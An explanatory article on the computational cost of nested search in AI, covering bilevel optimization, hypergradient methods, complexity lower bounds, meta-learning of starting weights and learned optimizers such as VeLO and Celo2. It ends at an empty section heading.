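# The computational cost of search within search, and which AI agent designs it favours

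## Search inside search, and how its cost is counted

In computer science, a search is a procedure that generates candidate answers to a problem, scores them, and keeps the best one it finds. A route planner searches over roads, and a chess program searches over moves. In a nested search, scoring each candidate requires running a second search or a whole learning process. For example, a program that searches for a better neural network layout must train a network with each layout it proposes to find out how good that layout is. The outer process proposes and selects candidates, and the inner process runs each time a candidate needs to be evaluated.

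Several ways of producing a capable AI agent have this nested structure. An evolution-like process could breed agents that learn during their lives. Researchers could search for better learning algorithms, or an agent could choose each action by first working out where the alternatives lead. Nested search takes a lot of computation, and some writers have concluded from this that certain kinds of agent cannot exist. Checking that conclusion requires a few definitions and some arithmetic.

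An objective is the rule that scores each candidate, such as by the length of a route or the number of mistakes a network makes. A policy is the rule that takes an agent from its situation to its next action. It may contain a search or be a set of habits. Most policies in current AI are neural networks, which are very large formulas with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs score well, so training is a search. Inference is using the network after training.

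Computational cost is usually measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines a petaFLOP as 10¹⁵ FLOP. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a rule of thumb for training compute, which is three times the number of operations in one pass through the network, multiplied by the number of examples processed. For the original Transformer, the 2017 network from which today's language models descend, this comes to about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP over 300,000 training steps.

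### Why the costs multiply

If the outer process makes K proposals, and the inner process needs T steps of c operations each to evaluate one proposal, the whole search takes K × T × c operations. For example, suppose an inner run takes 1,000,000 steps of 10⁹ operations each, or 10¹⁵ operations in total. An outer process that tries 1,000 proposals then takes 10¹⁸ operations. A machine that performs one petaFLOP per second would finish a single inner run in a second and the whole search in about 17 minutes.

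An engineer who suspects that the outer process searches poorly might add a third level, comparing 1,000 versions of that process by running a complete search with each. This would take 10²¹ operations, or eleven and a half days on the same machine. A fourth level of the same size would take about 32 years.

Real systems have additional costs. In *FunL2O* (2026), a language model proposed 48 formulas for preparing the data that a learned problem-solver receives. Each proposal required 15 minutes of retraining on one graphics processor (GPU), for a total of 12 GPU-hours. Testing the candidates took another 13.3 hours on an ordinary processor, and the model calls for the proposals cost $192. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) includes the cost of proposals in the formula: K × (cost of one proposal + inner evaluations × cost of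 each). In that system, a language model suggests a structure and a conventional optimizer tunes its numbers, using around 100 evaluations per suggestion. The tuning adds only 10–100% to the cost, because a model call costs so much more than a numerical evaluation. When every evaluation is a full training run, the evaluation costs more than the model call. Nesting can therefore add very little to the total when the inner process needs little computation.

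In *A Gradient Method for Multilevel Optimization*, Sato, Tanaka and Takeda (2021) derived a bound on the computing time of their algorithm, which handles any number of levels. The time to compute one direction of improvement at the top level grows with the product of the step counts at all the levels below. It also grows with the number of variables at every level except the lowest, and with other factors that rise with the number of levels. For a fixed number of levels the bound is polynomial, so a big enough computer can handle two or three, and the main difficulty comes from adding more. Most algorithms handle only two levels, according to *A stochastic gradient method for trilevel optimization* (2025).

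The computation in a three-level search need not be the product of three factors, though. In *Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026), a language model at the bottom level changes the settings of a training script, trains for 300 seconds, and keeps the change if the error falls. After every five trials, a second level revises the advice on what to try next. After every ten, a third level rewrites the code of the search itself. All of this happens within one run of 30 trials, so training takes two and a half hours with or without the upper levels, which add only model calls and some waiting. The average improvement on the script's error measure rose from 0.009 to 0.045, although that average rests on three repeats, one of which gained just 0.011. The system avoids multiplying the training time because it checks only that the new search code loads, and never runs complete searches to find out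 whether it beats the old code.

### What can break the multiplication

The number of proposals often contributes most to the total computation. According to *A Review on Bilevel Optimization* (2017), the number of inner problems grows exponentially with the number of variables the outer process controls. With ten values to try for each variable, three variables give 1,000 combinations and six give a million. Large spaces are impossible to search exhaustively. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023), a survey of automated searches for network layouts, lists common search spaces with more than 10²⁰ members. A better proposer therefore saves a lot of computation. The language model in *X-evolve* (2025) proposes a family of programs at a time, and the system needs roughly a hundredth as many model calls as FunSearch, an earlier program-searching system that drew about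 a million samples. But the system still has to test the members of each family, and testing may become the bottleneck.

The outer process can also shorten inner runs by stopping the weak ones early, if their early results predict their final ones. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) had language models forecast training runs after 20% of the budget. When only the run that the model GPT-5.6 Sol forecast to be best was continued, its final result was, on average, within 1% of the sweep's range from the best one. Two comparisons with the usual rule of keeping the current leaders showed savings of 33.5% and 42.6% of the training budget, which are useful but well short of a tenfold reduction. *OFMU* (2025), a method for making a model forget chosen data, takes only a few inner steps per outer step, which keeps its compute use close to that of an ordinary single loop.

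Running the inner jobs in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of jobs. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) makes this point about nested cross-validation, which picks a model's settings in an inner loop and tests the choice in an outer one. Splitting the inner data into three parts instead of five reduces the number of inner fits by 40%.

The largest savings in computation come from reusing inner runs. Early searches for network layouts trained every candidate from scratch, recorded its accuracy, and threw the trained parameters away. One of them used 450 GPUs for three to four days. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) made all candidates draw on one shared set of parameters. Their search took less than 16 hours on a single GPU, a more than thousandfold reduction in GPU-hours. The layout they found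 had a 2.89% error rate on a standard image test, against 2.65% for the 450-GPU search. In a later system, described in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020), a complete search took about as much computation as fully training four to eight models. However, sharing parameters makes the scores less reliable. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) found the estimates noisy and questioned whether the total saving in computation justified using the technique broadly.

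A gradient replaces trial and error by listing how the score would change with a small change to each parameter. A computer obtains it by a backward pass through the network, which Epoch AI estimates takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, hence the three in the rule of thumb. The work of three passes therefore gives a direction for every parameter, whereas nudging a million parameters one at a time would take a million passes. Cleverer trial and error does much better than that. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* cites a comparison on Atari video games in which learning with gradients needed 3 to 10 times fewer samples than an evolutionary method, with a larger advantage on harder problems. In a nested search, the outer process needs the gradient of its own objective, which is harder to get because the inner process lies between the outer parameters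 and that objective.

Finally, one can store results. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) describes methods that solve the inner problem for a few outer proposals, then fit an easily computed approximation that predicts the inner answer for the rest. Amortization takes this further by training a function that maps cases to answers. The training takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little.

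### Two questions about affordability

Consequentialist search means choosing among options by predicting their consequences and ranking those consequences by an objective. People use phrases like "outer-level consequentialist search" for two arrangements that require very different amounts of computation.

One question is whether anybody has enough computing power to run a process that selects whole agents by their results. Such a process, of which evolution is the familiar example, makes no predictions. It lets agents act and keeps the ones that did well. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a slow outer process, tied to real outcomes such as death or bankruptcy, that keeps a fast and possibly misguided inner learner in check. In a 2018 DeepMind project, for example, 30 agents learned a capture-the-flag video game from the points they scored during play, while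 an outer process replaced those that lost matches with altered copies of better ones. The computation required here is K × T × c, and the designer carries it out before the agent goes into use.

An agent may not have enough compute for its top level to choose everything it does by predicted consequences. The online essay *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* calls this total optimization, where the agent picks every action, even eating and sleeping, by consequentialist search for the same fixed final goals. The essay contrasts it with task-specific optimization, where an agent searches on some tasks, such as choosing a chess move or planning a trip, and otherwise acts on learned habits. If a total optimizer decides once a second among 1,000 options and uses 10⁹ operations to predict where each one leads, a year of activity takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, some thirty times as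 many as the outer search in the example above. It also has to finish each comparison within a second.

The essay argues that the outer process has the easier job because it has more compute and more time, and gets the consequences "for free" by watching what happens. A child who avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts doesn't have to model how a sore toe affects the chances of having descendants, as a total optimizer for reproductive success would. The point about modelling is right, but "for free" is an overstatement, because the outer process has to run every inner process to the end to observe the consequences, which is the T × c in the formula. Prediction can reduce the number of runs needed. PILCO, a system that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it, can master a simple pole-balancing task in as few as 10 attempts, where standard methods without a model may struggle to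 do so in 10,000. But the planning takes so much computation that PILCO cannot handle tasks much more complex than that one.

Answering one question therefore doesn't settle the other. Rerunning something like evolution might take more computation than anyone could supply, even if a planning agent needed little to run. A planner could also be too slow to be useful in a world where selecting agents by their results works well.

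### What "competitive" means

A design is competitive to the extent that it outperforms the alternatives for the same total compute, counting design, training and use. If the design search takes D, the final training takes R, and each of N uses takes u, the total is D + R + N × u. A high D can be worthwhile when N is large. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) reports on a learned optimizer, a network that adjusts other networks during their training. Producing it took around 60,000 processor cores for about a month, or some 5,000 core-years. If it then saved one core-year in every training run that used it, it would need about 5,000 runs to save as much compute as it took to produce, so it would be a very poor choice for a designer who needed only ten.

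Leaving out part of the total computation can change which method seems better. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) studied evolutionary systems, in which a language model repeatedly edits the best programs found so far. Researchers usually compare these with independent sampling, where the model writes each program from scratch, and allow both methods the same number of programs. But an edit uses about six times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), because the model has to read the earlier programs first. With equal tokens, the evolutionary systems won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. They won the other three by 23–28%, all on a single geometry problem where editing a good answer kept producing better ones. The evolutionary systems were still improving when the comparison stopped, so the true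 margins may be larger.

Even when computation is counted honestly, three claims about a design are easy to confuse. The design may be impossible, because no budget would be enough. It may need more computation than a rival, in which case cheaper hardware or a better algorithm can change the verdict, and someone with a lot at stake may use it anyway. Or training may not reach it, because training settles on something else first. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* moves between all three. It opens with the claim that the laws of physics rule out total optimization in the real world (though it allows that simple settings such as tic-tac-toe are more tractable), later calls consequentialist reasoning "an incredibly expensive way to do inference", and adds that selection can supply habits that do the job with less computation. Showing physical impossibility would require an argument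 about every possible algorithm. Showing that a design needs more computation requires measuring it against a named rival. And if training favours habits, we can conclude little from that about what a programmer could build on purpose, for instance by writing a search procedure around a network that has only learned habits.

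## Bilevel optimization: what it costs to optimize through another optimization

A bilevel problem is a nested search in which both levels minimize something. The outer process picks x, the inner process finds the y that is best for that x, and the outer score depends on both:

min over x of f(x, y*(x)), where y*(x) = argmin over y of g(x, y).

Here g is the inner objective, f is the outer objective, and "argmin" means the value of y that minimizes g. For example, when choosing training data, x can hold a weight for each training example and y can hold the parameters of a network. Then g is the weighted error on the training examples, and f is the error on a small set of hand-checked examples.

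A set of 100,000 examples has 100,000 weights to adjust, so the outer process needs a gradient. Researchers call the gradient of F(x) = f(x, y*(x)) the hypergradient. It is hard to compute because changing x also changes y*(x), and nobody has a formula for y*(x) when y is a trained network.

### Where the hypergradient comes from

At the inner minimum, g has zero slope in every direction of y, so ∂g/∂y = 0 at the point (x, y*(x)). This holds for every x, which means we can differentiate both sides with respect to x. Write H for the matrix of second derivatives of g in y (the Hessian), and C for the matrix that records how the slope ∂g/∂y changes with x. Then

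C + H (dy*/dx) = 0, and therefore dy*/dx = −H⁻¹C.

By the implicit function theorem, this step is valid when g has continuous second derivatives and H has an inverse. The chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

∇F(x) = ∂f/∂x − Cᵀ H⁻¹ ∂f/∂y.

The first term is the effect of x with the inner answer held fixed, and the rest is the effect x has by changing the inner answer.

H⁻¹ is the computationally demanding part of the formula. The Hessian of a network with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it impractical to store, let alone invert. But the formula needs only one vector v that satisfies Hv = ∂f/∂y, and iterative methods can find v by multiplying H by a series of vectors. Automatic differentiation can compute each of these Hessian-vector products without forming H, using a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient.

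The Hessian also determines how hard the problem is, because it describes the curvature of the inner objective g. Where g is nearly flat, a small change in g can move its minimum a long way. Most of the theory assumes that g is strongly convex in y, meaning its curvature is at least some positive number μ in every direction. The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest.

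### A small example

Suppose the outer problem has one variable, x, and the inner problem minimizes g = ½(y₁ − x)² + 0.05(y₂ − x)² over y₁ and y₂. The curvatures of g in y₁ and y₂ are 1 and 0.1, so the condition number κ is 10. The minimum is at y₁ = y₂ = x, so the true derivatives of both solutions with respect to x are exactly 1.

Suppose an engineer who doesn't know this runs gradient descent on y from zero, with steps of size 1. The first step sets y₁ equal to x. But each step moves y₂ only a tenth of its remaining distance to x, so after T steps y₂ = (1 − 0.9ᵀ)x, and its derivative with respect to x is 1 − 0.9ᵀ. After 10 steps the derivative is 0.65, which is 35% below the correct value of 1. Getting the error under 1% takes 44 steps. If the weak curvature were 0.01, it would take 459.

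If x is a single number and f depends only on y₂, the computed hypergradient has the right sign but is too small, which does little harm. With many outer variables, the shortfall differs across directions, so the computed hypergradient is biased toward whatever the inner process learns quickly.

### Ways to compute it

Unrolling treats the T inner steps as one long formula and differentiates it from the end back to the beginning. The time is proportional to T, as in an ordinary backward pass, but the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every step. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* that a single inner step of a large model typically fills the chip's memory. The usual remedy is to store only the parameters and the optimizer's running averages at each step, and to recompute everything else when the backward pass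 reaches that step. With the Adam optimizer, a billion-parameter model still needs about 12 gigabytes of storage per step, or about 12 terabytes for 1,024 steps.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced REPLAY, an algorithm that stores fewer states and reruns stretches of training to recover the missing ones. For a k that the user chooses, it keeps on the order of k × logₖ(T) states and runs the training 1 + logₖ(T) times. For 1,024 steps, k = 32 requires about 64 stored states and three runs, while k = 2 requires about 20 states and eleven runs. REPLAY computes the exact derivative of the final model, whether or not training reached a minimum.

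Carrying the derivatives forward alongside the inner run avoids the storage, but the work must be repeated for every outer variable. The method therefore suits a few settings, such as a learning rate, but not 100,000 data weights.

Truncation differentiates only the last few inner steps. If the engineer in the example runs the inner process to convergence and then differentiates the last two steps, the derivative is exact in the strong direction but only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of its true value in the weak direction. The backward pass needs time and memory for two steps instead of T, but the result is biased toward directions that converge quickly.

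Implicit differentiation uses the formula with H⁻¹ directly. It needs only the final y, so its memory does not grow with T, and the inner process can use any method to reach y. Solving for v takes extra time. A simple series of Hessian-vector products converges exactly as slowly as gradient descent, with the same 35% error after ten products in the example. The conjugate gradient method solves the example in two products because there are only two distinct curvatures. In general, the number of products it needs grows with √κ. However, the formula is correct only at an inner minimum, and training usually stops before reaching one.

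Some methods use only first derivatives. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Accuracy Gap in Stochastic First-Order Bilevel Optimization*, solve the inner problem twice, once as given and once with a small tilt t × ⟨a, y⟩ added to g, where a is the current value of ∂f/∂y. They then take the difference between the slopes of g in x at the two solutions and divide it by t. In the example, with f depending on y₂ so that a = (0, 1), the tilt moves y₂ from x to x − 10t. The slope of g in x changes by t, so dividing by t gives 1, the correct answer. The answer is exact because the inner problem is quadratic. When the curvature varies, the tilt has to be small for the answer to be accurate.

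Single-loop methods alternate one step on y with one step on x, without solving the inner problem fully each time. Each step on y starts from the current y (a warm start), since a small change in x should move the minimum only slightly. This saves computation but limits how fast x can move. In the example, if x shifts by δ at every outer step, y₂ ends up trailing it by about 10δ, so a flatter valley requires smaller outer steps.

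The proven guarantees reflect that limit. *An Ω(κ_y⁸ε⁻⁶) Lower Bound for Stochastic NC-SC Bilevel Optimization with First-order Oracles* (Gu, Wu and Yang, 2026) compares upper bounds on the number of noisy gradients that different methods need to reach accuracy ε. The bound is about κ¹¹ε⁻⁶ for the best method with a separate inner loop and about κ¹⁷ε⁻⁶ for a single-loop method, which is a million times larger when κ is 10. Because these are only upper bounds, single-loop methods may do much better on a given problem.

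| Method | Time for one hypergradient | Memory | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | T inner steps, forward and back | T states, or fewer with reruns | Inner run stops early |
| Truncation to K steps | Inner run, then K steps back | K states | Weak directions come out too small |
| Implicit differentiation | Inner solution plus Hessian-vector products | One state and a few vectors | Inner answer not at a minimum |
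| First derivatives only | Two inner solutions | Two copies of y | Size of the tilt, and noise |
| Single loop | One or a few steps at each level | A few vectors | y lags behind x |

### How many gradients the worst case takes

Theorists measure difficulty by the number of queries an algorithm makes before it reaches a point where the hypergradient's length is at most ε. In each query, the algorithm picks a point (x, y) and an "oracle" returns the gradients there. A lower bound of order ε⁻⁶ means that on some problem, every algorithm of the stated kind needs at least that many queries, up to a constant factor. Making ε ten times smaller then multiplies this minimum by a million.

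In the noisy version, the oracle returns gradients that are right on average but have variance σ². Neural network training is noisy in this way because each gradient comes from a small batch of examples. For ordinary minimization of a smooth nonconvex function from such gradients, ε⁻⁴ queries are necessary and sufficient. It was unclear whether bilevel problems need more until *Lower Complexity Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (2025) raised the lower bound to κ^(5/2) ε⁻⁴, showing that they are strictly harder. The paper left open an ε⁻⁶ bound for the standard oracle.

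In September 2026 Gu and colleagues proved that, for all sufficiently small ε, every algorithm needs at least on the order of σ²κ⁸ε⁻⁶ noisy gradients on the hardest problems of the class. This holds even if the algorithm is randomized and chooses each query based on all earlier answers. In this class, f may be nonconvex, g is strongly convex in y, the gradients of both and the Hessian of g change at a limited rate, and ∂f/∂y is bounded.

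Their hard problem contains a long chain of coordinates that an algorithm can discover only in order, and each query reveals the next one with only a small probability. The chain has on the order of κ²ε⁻² coordinates, and each takes on the order of σ²κ⁶ε⁻⁴ queries to find when noise dominates. The bound is the product of these two numbers. Nesting allows the probability to be so small. The hidden signal enters the inner gradient shrunk by a factor of about κ, so it adds little variance, and H⁻¹ then magnifies it by κ, which gives it its full effect on the hypergradient.

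The tilting method shows how the same exponent arises in an algorithm. If the curvature of g varies, the tilt t causes an error proportional to t, so t has to be about as small as ε. Dividing by t then magnifies the noise in the inner gradients by 1/ε. To end with an error of ε, the algorithm must average that noise down to ε² before dividing, which takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples per outer step. With about ε⁻² outer steps, the total is on the order of ε⁻⁶ samples. If the Hessian of g is constant, t can stay at 1, each outer step takes only about ε⁻² samples, and the total falls to ε⁻⁴.

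Zhang and colleagues turned this into upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. With the other constants set to 1, the number of queries is of order

κ^(7/2) ε⁻² + κ⁴ σ_f² ε⁻⁴ + κ¹¹ σ_g² ε⁻⁶,

where σ_f² is the noise variance in the outer gradients and σ_g² that in the inner ones. With exact gradients, then, the price of accuracy is only ε⁻², the same power as for ordinary nonconvex minimization. But very little inner noise is enough to make the last term the largest. With κ = 10 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, it takes over once the noise has a standard deviation of about two millionths.

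Methods that use Hessian-vector products can reach ε⁻⁴ even with noise, so restricting methods to first derivatives seems to add a lot of computation. But Gu and colleagues point out that the ε⁻⁴ results also require stronger smoothness, so part of that gap comes from the assumptions. Hessian-vector products also don't remove the extra computation that nesting requires. In *Lower Bounds and Accelerated Algorithms for Bilevel Optimization*, Ji and Liang (2021) allowed these products, used exact gradients, and took F to be strongly convex as well. They compared bilevel problems with minimax problems, in which the two levels share one objective that one minimizes and the other maximizes. The bilevel lower bound was still larger than the best achievable minimax complexity by a factor of 1/√μ, which is ten for an inner curvature of 0.01.

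### When the inner answer jumps

All of these bounds are polynomial, but the problem can be much harder without strong convexity. Let y lie between −1 and 1, and let the inner objective be g = xy, which is convex in y but has no curvature. The best y is −1 when x is positive and 1 when x is negative, so it jumps as x crosses zero. Its derivative is zero everywhere else, so the hypergradient can't be used to locate the jump. Chen, Xu and Zhang proved in 2024 that when the inner problem is convex but not strongly convex, finding a point with a small hypergradient can be intractable for "zero-respecting" algorithms, a large family that moves only along coordinates revealed by earlier gradients.

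Linear bilevel problems, with linear objectives and constraints at both levels, have the same kind of jumps, because the inner answer sits at a corner of the allowed region and switches corners as x changes. A single linear program is easy to solve, but Hansen, Jaumard and Savard proved in 1992 that the bilevel version is strongly NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. With yes-or-no variables at both levels, even checking one proposed x can require solving an NP-hard inner problem. Robert Jeroslow showed in 1985 that adding further levels moves such problems up the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that most researchers believe get strictly harder.

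Designers often get around this hardness by changing the problem. Picking the best subset of training data is NP-hard even for linear models, as *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) notes. The пaper replaces the keep-or-drop choice with a weight between 0 and 1, which can be optimized using gradients. This method finds a good subset but doesn't guarantee the best one.

### Neural networks outside the assumptions

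The ε⁻⁶ bound does not predict the cost of bilevel optimization for neural networks. The loss of a deep network is not strongly convex in its parameters, since reordering the units in a layer changes the parameters but not the network's behaviour. A typical network therefore lies outside the class of problems for which the matching upper bounds hold. The lower bounds concern the worst problem in that class, a chain constructed to be hard, with as many dimensions as the proof needs. They also assume that the algorithm does not use Hessian-vector products, which standard software can compute. A designer who wants better training data can also stop at the first useful improvement, long before the hypergradient is small.

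Without these assumptions, their guarantees no longer hold. Engstrom and colleagues computed exact hypergradients, which they call metagradients, through ordinary training runs. They found them often infinite and generally unhelpful, because tiny changes in the setup led to erratic changes in the trained model. They had to alter the training to make it "metasmooth", which for an image classifier involved using wider layers, moving the normalization layers, and scaling down the output. The smoothest versions were slightly less accurate.

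After such changes, the method worked well on some tasks. When choosing data for an image-and-text model, it improved on the previous best selection by about as much as that selection had improved on no filtering. But it only matched a schedule found by grid search when setting the learning rate over the course of training. A gradient has less of an advantage when there are few variables to set.

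An exact metagradient through a whole training run takes about three to five times as much compute as the training itself, according to Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*. That is little for a derivative with respect to every training example, but it covers only one outer objective. Measuring how the training data affected 500 separate predictions takes 500 metagradients, each computed by replaying the training run backward. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to use fewer replays by applying them to well-chosen mixtures of predictions. On an image classifier, estimates from 100 replays for 500 predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the results of actual retraining, compared with 0.91 for all 500 replays. Bilevel optimization needs only one metagradient at a time because it has a single outer score, but it needs a new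 one each time x changes.

### What it costs at scale

Google DeepMind measured the overhead of bilevel optimization in DataRater, a 50-million-parameter network that scores text by how useful it is to train on. The outer process adjusts the scorer, and the inner process trains eight 400-million-parameter language models on text weighted by the scorer. To fit this into memory, Calian and colleagues differentiated through only two inner steps at a time and used a technique of Kemaev and colleagues that combines forward and backward differentiation. In benchmarks, the technique reduced the memory for intermediate results by about three quarters in most configurations and by more than 90% in the best. It reduced running time by at most 25%, with a median of 12%. The technique therefore lets much larger models fit on a chip, but the amount of computation stays nearly the same.

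Training the scorer took about 58.4% of the computation needed to train one language model with a billion parameters. On the least filtered text, a billion-parameter model trained on the scorer's selection matched the ordinary result with up to 46.6% less computation. That figure includes the computation for filtering but not for training the scorer. At the largest saving, the scorer therefore has to be used for two such models before it saves more computation than its training took. At a saving of 20%, it would have to be used for three. On text that people had already filtered carefully, the gains were minor, and on some measures training on the selected text never matched the ordinary result, so the scorer may never save as much computation there as its training took.

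Two steps is a very short window, and the evidence on whether it is enough is mixed. Calian and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight steps and found that two did about as well as more. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, differentiated through 5–10% of a training run at a time, about a hundred steps on their largest data set, and found that windows of one or a few steps did significantly worse. The two findings are compatible, because two short windows can both miss almost all of the weak derivative and so give results that an experimenter could hardly tell apart. In the quadratic example with a weak curvature of 0.001, two steps recover 0.2% of the weak derivative and eight recover 0.8%.

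Driss and colleagues weighted training examples for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. With 77,000 training pairs, their method needed four passes, or 58.3 GPU-hours, to outperform every method in the comparison that used less computation. They learned the weights on a model with half a billion parameters and reused them unchanged to train models of up to 7 billion, which also improved. A training pass at 7 billion parameters takes about 14 times as much computation as one at half a billion. If each pass with metagradients takes three to five times as much computation as an ordinary one, the whole search on the small model takes about as much as one ordinary pass on the large one.

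## Searching for learning algorithms and agent designs

In the largest examples so far, the outer process chose training data. It can also adjust the learner itself, which is called meta-learning. The narrowest version chooses a few settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Wider versions choose the initial parameters, the rule that turns gradients into training steps, the rule by which an agent learns from rewards, or the agent's whole program. A wider search can include designs that no engineer would have listed in advance, but the search space is larger and scoring a proposal often takes a longer inner run.

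Engineers mostly tune settings by trial and error. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) ran two such searches on 83 small training tasks. One tried 15 learning rates per task and the other tried 1,000 combinations of several settings, so tuning multiplied the training computation by 15 or 1,000, and each result served only one task. The paper also tested a fixed list of ten combinations, which an earlier project had picked for their results on many other tasks. With ten runs per task, the list did much better than the 15 learning rates. The earlier project searched only once, and anyone can reuse its list. The wider searches below aim for the same kind of reuse. *Iterative Amortized Inference* sorts them by what they store for later tasks, such as starting weights or learned updates.

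### Starting weights

A network can learn a new task in a few steps if its parameters, or weights, start from well-chosen values. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, searches for such values. Write w for the starting weights and L for the loss (the error) on one task. After a single inner step of size α, the weights are

w′ = w − α∇L(w).

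The outer process minimizes the loss at w′, averaged over many tasks. By the chain rule, each task contributes

(I − αH) ∇L(w′)

to the outer gradient, where H is the Hessian of L at w and I is the identity matrix. The first-order form of MAML leaves out αH. It computes the gradient after learning and applies it to the weights from before learning, so it needs no second derivatives and doesn't have to store the inner steps.

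A small example shows what this shortcut loses. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and two tasks. Task A has its minimum at 0 and a curvature of 1, task B has its minimum at 1 and a curvature of 0.2, and the learner takes one step of size 0.5. Ordinary training on both tasks at once settles at w = 0.17, close to A's minimum because A's loss is steeper. But one step covers half of the distance to A's minimum and only a tenth of the distance to B's, so starting nearer to B's minimum is better. Full MAML finds the best start, 0.39, while the first-order form settles at 0.26. Measured by average loss after the step, the first-order form achieves about two thirds of full MAML's improvement over ordinary training.

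Each of MAML's inner runs learns from a whole dataset, so the outer process needs a large collection of datasets. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by treating every text as a learning task. As the language model reads, it takes a gradient step after every thousand tokens or so to improve its predictions of those tokens, changing some of the layers in the last quarter of the network. This stores information from a long document in the weights, so the model needs to look back over only the last 8,000 tokens instead of the whole text. During the original training, the outer process runs the same procedure on each training text and adjusts the starting weights to reduce the resulting loss. In a small test, learning while reading barely helped when the starting weights came from ordinary training, but with meta-learned starting weights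 the model did almost as well as a standard Transformer that looks back at the whole text.

The method also worked at 3 billion parameters. On texts of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted the next token better than the standard Transformer and processed the text 2.7 times as fast. But it was much worse at exact recall. It found a passkey hidden in a text of that length 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard Transformer.

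With meta-learning, training took 3.4 times as long as for the standard Transformer on texts of 8,000 tokens, but was 1.2 times as fast on texts of 128,000 tokens. Developers usually spend most of their training compute on short texts, so the slowdown matters more than the speedup. Some of the slowdown comes from software, because the fast attention routine that standard training uses can't compute gradients of gradients. Tandon and colleagues suggest, but did not test, starting from an ordinary trained model and meta-training it only briefly.

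A factor of 3.4 is small for a nested search because each inner run is one pass through one text, which ordinary training would require anyway.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to more than two levels. It describes a model as a set of optimization problems that update at different rates. When a standard Transformer is in use, its attention layers respond to every new token, while its other layers never change. The paper's model, Hope, adds rates in between. Some blocks update often and forget quickly, while others update rarely and retain information for longer. All the levels process the same stream of text, and none has to restart another, so in use the total computation is the sum of the levels' computation rather than the product.

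### Rules for updating a network

Most networks train with Adam or a variant, a hand-written rule that sets each parameter's step from running averages of its recent gradients. A learned optimizer replaces this rule with a neural network. In VeLO, one network takes summary statistics for a block of parameters and produces the weights of a second, tiny network, which computes the step for each parameter in the block. The search is over the first network's weights, and each inner run trains a model from start to finish.

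Exact gradients through such long training runs tend to be erratic, so Metz and colleagues trained their optimizer with evolution strategies. This method perturbs the optimizer's weights at random, trains models to completion with each version, and moves the weights toward the perturbations that gave better results. The search took about 4,000 TPU-months (TPUs are Google's AI chips), around a hundred times the compute of the group's earlier work on learned optimizers.

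On all 83 small tasks, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and on about half of them it was more than four times as fast. A single VeLO run also beat the 1,000-run search on more than 85% of the tasks. But VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs of more than about 200,000 steps, and it was unstable on a language model with 8 billion parameters.

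In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings, on four tasks from an industry benchmark. They found no consistent advantage in speed or final loss. VeLO also needs to be given the length of the run in advance, and changing the stated length by a quarter determined whether it reached some of the targets. A search that takes 4,000 TPU-months can be justified only by savings on new tasks, so these results undermine the case for it.

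Later learned optimizers needed far less compute than VeLO. VeLO did benefit from its compute. In *Celo* (2025), the version that took 4,000 TPU-months scored 1.41 on 17 new tasks, while the same network scored 0.96 after meta-training on only four small tasks. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) achieved more by changing what the search has to find. Its learned rule determines only the direction of each step, while a fixed formula normalizes the step's size and the user chooses the learning rate. Meta-training on four tasks, each classifying 8 × 8-pixel images, took 4.5 GPU-hours. VeLO's search took about 650,000 times as many chip-hours, though on a different kind of chip.

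The Celo2 rule then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than any in the search, and did at least as well as VeLO and a tuned version of Adam. By the rule of thumb for training compute, this run takes about 10²⁰ operations. The search took 4.5 GPU-hours, which at 10¹⁴ operations per second is less than 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. This is far less than the single training run, so even a small saving per run would make up for the computation used in the search.

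However, much of Celo2 is designed by humans. It passes each step through a hand-written procedure borrowed from Muon, a recent optimizer, and performs about as well as Muon does. So the search now takes very little compute, but it has not yet clearly improved on the best human-written rules.

### Rules for learning from rewards

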